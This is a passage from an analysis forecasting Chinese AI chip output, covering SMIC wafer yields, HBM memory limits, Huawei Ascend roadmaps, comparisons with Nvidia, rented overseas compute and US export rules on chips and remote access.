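60,000 × 12 × 143 × 0.35 / 2 ≈ 18 million chips

A 35% yield corresponds to about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, which is already higher than most estimates for N+2. Doubling the defect density would square the yield, reducing it to about 12% and output to about 6 million chips. That is still four times the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026, and about 25 times the number that Chinese HBM could support.

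But SMIC can't use all its wafers for Huawei's AI chips. If Huawei's phones take 10,000 wafers a month and other products take the same number, 40,000 remain for AI chips. If SMIC's real capacity is closer to 35,000, as some figures in the TMTPost essay imply, only 15,000 remain, and only some of those may be N+3 wafers. The next table shows how many chips Huawei could make from different numbers of wafers, assuming one package in five fails.

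| Wafers per month for the Ascend 950 | Chips per year at 35% yield | Chips per year at 12% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 9.6 million | 3.4 million |
| 15,000 | 3.6 million | 1.3 million |
| 5,000 | 1.2 million | 0.4 million |

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s. A shortage of logic dies would keep Huawei from making that many if it got fewer than about 4,500 N+3 wafers a month at the higher yield, or 13,000 at the lower one. Both figures are small compared with SMIC's estimated total capacity, but N+3 output could plausibly fall short of them in the process's first full year.

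Logic is more likely to be the limit by 2030, because the Ascend 980 would need much more silicon than the 950. Epoch AI expects SMIC's N+4 process to increase transistor density by only about 20%. Even if better circuit design also doubled the arithmetic that each transistor does, the 980 would need more than three times the silicon of the 950 to be eight times as fast, or six to seven 400 mm² dies instead of two.

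Making 3 to 4.5 million of those chips would take roughly 40,000 to 60,000 wafers a month at a 35% yield, and 115,000 to 175,000 at 12%. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, across all products. The optimistic forecast for 2030 requires a huge increase in memory production, and also requires SMIC to add capacity or improve its yields. Yield has little effect on the forecast while memory is scarce, but it could limit how many chips are made once memory is plentiful.

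### Other forecasts

In 2025 McGuire also forecast a widening gap, using a simpler method. In the more aggressive of two scenarios, Huawei at least doubles its production each year, to 4 million chips in 2027. Its output still falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips improve faster. In the other scenario, with half as many chips, Huawei's output is 1% of Nvidia's in 2027.

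McGuire didn't model memory or yield, so the agreement with Epoch AI is partly luck. McGuire's 4% for 2026 assumes 2 million Ascend chips, half of them 910Cs, while Epoch AI expects 1.5 million, most of them the less powerful 950. But both forecasts rely on the same large difference in speed between the companies' chips, and only a very large error in Huawei's chip count would overturn either one.

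SemiAnalysis has a much higher estimate of what Huawei could make if memory were not a constraint. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that SMIC's logic capacity could support more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, compared with about 300,000 using Chinese HBM. Five million would provide almost 4 million H100e of computing power, or about a sixth of Nvidia's output this year. If SMIC really has that much capacity, the controls on HBM may be preventing Huawei from producing most of that computing power.

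TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers a strategy in which SMIC doubles its wafer capacity and Huawei uses advanced packaging to make up for its older process. Doubling the number of wafers would help Huawei little while HBM is scarce, although the company could supply more chips with slower memory.

Forecasts for memory have risen quickly. In 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to reach 490,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2030. Epoch AI now reports that analysts expect CXMT to triple its capacity by then, which would take it to about a million. Some estimates put China's total at 1.4 million by the end of 2030. Epoch AI already assumes faster growth in its optimistic scenario, to 2 million. Besides making more wafers, CXMT and its partners have to stack the dies with far fewer losses than today.

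An earlier forecast from the same group shows how trends can mislead. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, July 2025) noted that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips had grown by about 24% a year, compared with 13% for other chips. It said Chinese chips could match the others' bandwidth by the next generation if that continued, but warned that controls on HBM stood in the way. At the time, Nvidia's B200 had a bandwidth of 8 TB per second and Huawei's 910C had 3.2 TB. In the next generation, Nvidia's Rubin reached 22 TB and Huawei's 950DT reached 4 TB. The paper's main conclusion, that China would stay at least one generation behind, has held up much better.

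Huawei has also accelerated its roadmap. The September 2026 version aims for a sevenfold gain over two generations, while the earlier one implied a fourfold gain, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Part of the increase comes from circuits for low-precision arithmetic, which suits current AI models but doesn't show up in a measure that uses 8-bit speeds. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to be around four years behind Nvidia through 2030.

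### Weak points in the forecast

Epoch AI mainly measures chip output by peak arithmetic, but memory bandwidth is more useful for comparing how well chips generate text. By bandwidth, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028, about three times its share by peak arithmetic in each year. If a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two provide the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

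Training a large model is harder on Huawei's chips than the peak figures imply. The 910C has 76% of the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it performed only 60% as well, according to McGuire. Epoch AI says DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

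Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips and its newest design links 8,192, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can send data to any other at full speed, but in Huawei's largest system, data for a distant chip passes through shared links that can become congested. The benefit of connecting more chips therefore depends on software keeping most traffic local. Huawei hasn't published measurements that show how well this works.

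The forecast also uses Huawei to represent China and Nvidia to represent the United States. By ChinaTalk's count, Huawei has supplied a little over three-quarters of the computing power in Chinese-designed AI chips. In Epoch AI's forecast for 2028, about a third of China's HBM goes to other companies. If those companies got as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei does, China's total would be about 1.5 million H100e instead of 1 million. However, McGuire estimated that Google's AI chips in 2025 had about a third as much total computing power as Nvidia's, while Cambricon's might reach 12% of Huawei's. Including every company would therefore probably increase the American lead.

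Smuggling is the least certain input, so Epoch AI tested an extreme case. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese companies, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would rise to about 11 million H100e, still only 11% of Nvidia's. The test covers only smuggled memory. Companies can also smuggle in complete Nvidia chips, which don't depend on Huawei or SMIC.

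### China's other compute

Chinese companies get most of their computing power from outside the domestic chip industry. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips they had acquired, mostly up to the end of 2025, and those they rented abroad.

| Source | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
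| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Rented in overseas data centres | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The first row is partly foreign, since it includes Huawei's chips with TSMC dies and Korean memory. The legal imports are mostly chips that Nvidia designed to fit under US limits, such as the H20. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, and each counts as only 0.15 H100e, although its fast memory makes it good at running models.

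The rented share is the hardest to estimate. ChinaTalk assigned ranges to known projects, such as a cluster in Malaysia that Oracle runs for ByteDance, then applied a multiplier to account for projects nobody has found. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) concluded that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could raise China's computing power by over 60%. ChinaTalk's figures imply a 56% increase. Both estimates were made without access to the cloud companies' customer records.

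Chinese companies can probably use the rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances. During training, most of the data travels between chips in the same data centre, and Patel and colleagues report that ByteDance trained its Seed models on a cloud in the United States. Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than the delay, particularly for serving users in China.

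Other estimates partly support the total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* started from the computing power Chinese AI companies need and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two estimates were made independently, but both relied on guesses for important inputs, so the close match may be a coincidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of 660,000 H100e for smuggled chips through 2025, about a third of China's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million without rented chips.

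US policy affects these sources faster than it affects chip factories. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department began considering licences to export Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100. If Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s, a number McGuire used to illustrate the risk, they would provide more than three times the compute of Huawei's 2026 output.

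Actual imports have been much smaller. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Their total compute depends heavily on the mix of chips, from about 100,000 H100e if they were all H20s to about 680,000 H100e if they were all H200s.

On 15 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to restrict the renting of advanced chips (BIS 2026). It said the rule should stop companies from getting around export limits through data centres in other countries. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains, but those companies could still rent chips owned by others.

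The new rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by spreading chips across sites.

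Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US companies.

Losing overseas computing power could seriously hurt Chinese AI companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites sources who said that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Another, Z.AI, may have to delay its next large model into 2027, though one source attributed this partly to American companies' efforts to stop rivals from training on their models' answers.

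ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100e of compute. If they lost all of it, the loss would be larger than Huawei's entire output in 2026. Some companies will probably get licences, use smaller data centres or hide who the customer is, so the real loss should be smaller.

### What this means for national and world forecasts

If Huawei's 2026 output is really 1.76 million H100e, twice Epoch AI's estimate, the extra 880,000 would equal 3.8% of Nvidia's output for the year and a smaller share of the world's. Epoch AI's uncertainty about Nvidia's output is probably larger than that. Even a fairly large error about SMIC's yield or CXMT's stacking would therefore have little effect on a forecast of world computing power.

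The same error would be large for China. If Chinese companies had 2.8 million H100e at the start of 2026 and Huawei added 880,000, doubling Huawei's output would raise the year-end total by about 24%. The extra 880,000 would equal nearly half of what they owned at the start of the year, excluding rented chips.

China's share of the world's computing power depends heavily on which chips a forecaster counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk compares its total for China with 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide. On that basis, China had about 9% if smuggled chips and chips from all Chinese designers are included, and 14% if rented chips are added.

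The best-known published forecast is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which underlies AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress from the AI Futures Project. It estimated the world's production in H100e from supply-chain bottlenecks, then divided the computing power among companies and countries. A critic in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* complained that the production section "basically completely ignores China". The forecast does include Chinese production, smuggling and legal imports in its estimate of China's total. The critic's main example, Huawei's 384-chip system, is evidence of how well Huawei can connect its chips, but it is weak evidence of how many it can make.

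Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* reports that the AI Futures Project's figures give China 11% of the world's AI computing power in 2026 and nearly 16% by the end of the decade. Europe 2031, a forecast for European policy that draws heavily on Dean's forecast, puts China's share at about 15% by 2031. It supports its starting point with an Epoch AI estimate of 11.5%, but that estimate measures electrical power. China's less efficient chips use more electricity for the same work, so its share of computing is lower than its share of electrical power.

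A rising Chinese share is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei. Suppose Nvidia makes 23 million H100e in 2026, 50 million in 2027 and 100 million in 2028, while Huawei makes 880,000, 500,000 and 1 million in the same years. The 2027 figures are assumptions. Without new imports or rentals, China's share of all the chips made to date would fall from about 9% to between 2% and 3% by the end of 2028, even if other Chinese designers added 40% to Huawei's output.

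To reach a 16% share, China would have to import or rent tens of millions of H100e, or increase its own production far faster than Epoch AI expects. Dean published his forecast in April 2025, before most of the evidence about China's HBM shortage came out. A current forecast should probably show China's share falling until at least 2028, unless the United States allows large exports.

### Three scenarios

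**Early domestic EUV.** Suppose a Chinese EUV machine is ready for production in 2030, years earlier than most forecasters expect. With a 100-watt light source, it might expose about 37 wafers an hour, a sixth as many as ASML's machines. Five or six such machines, running half the time, could print 14 layers on 5,000 wafers a month.

China's first process to use EUV machines would probably be similar to TSMC's 5 nm process, whose density SMIC may already have matched with N+4. The main gain would be fewer defects, because the process would have fewer steps. If the defect density halved, the yield of a 400 mm² die would rise from 35% to 59%, and 5,000 EUV wafers would supply as many working dies as about 8,500 DUV wafers. That gain is small compared with the 40,000 to 60,000 wafers a month that the optimistic forecast requires. EUV would matter much more in the 2030s, when China could add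 machines and move to denser processes, and when logic may be scarcer than memory.

Huawei could supply more compute if LogicFolding, its chip-stacking method, worked on large dies. It plans its first AI chip with LogicFolding for about 2030. If it could use the method in 2028 and double the computing power of each chip without adding memory, its output using Chinese HBM would rise from about 1 million H100e to 2 million, or 2% of Nvidia's. That is an upper limit, because heat would probably force a stacked chip to run more slowly, and extra arithmetic doesn't help when a chip is waiting for data.

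Stacking dies would require many more wafers. Making a million chips a year with two 400 mm² dies each takes about 4,200 wafers a month at a 35% yield. If each die became a stack of two, and Huawei bonded whole wafers without testing them first, the same number of chips would take about 24,000 wafers a month. A company with spare logic wafers and too little memory might accept that. But if logic wafers are also scarce by 2030, using them for unstacked chips would provide almost three times as much computing power, provided there was enough memory for those chips.

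If a ban on servicing DUV scanners cut their running time at SMIC from 70% to 50%, output would fall from 60,000 wafers a month to about 43,000. Even if defect density also doubled, SMIC could supply dies for about 4.5 million Ascend 950s a year if it made nothing else. After setting aside wafers for phones and other products, Huawei might still have enough logic dies for as many AI chips as its memory supply allows in the next year or two.

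The MATCH Act would also cover CXMT, and a drop in CXMT's HBM production would directly reduce Huawei's output. If that production fell by 29%, in proportion to the scanners' running time, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM in 2028 would fall from 1 million to about 710,000 H100e. CXMT could avoid much of that loss by shifting wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, because HBM would use only about 20% of its wafers that year.

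The effect on logic would be greater by 2030. If SMIC made 80,000 advanced wafers a month and lost 29% of that output, about 57,000 would remain, or 37,000 after subtracting 20,000 for phones and other products. That is too few to meet the optimistic forecast even at a 35% yield, and poorly maintained scanners would probably lower the yield too. Domestic DUV scanners could replace some of the lost output by then if the trials that began in 2026 go well.
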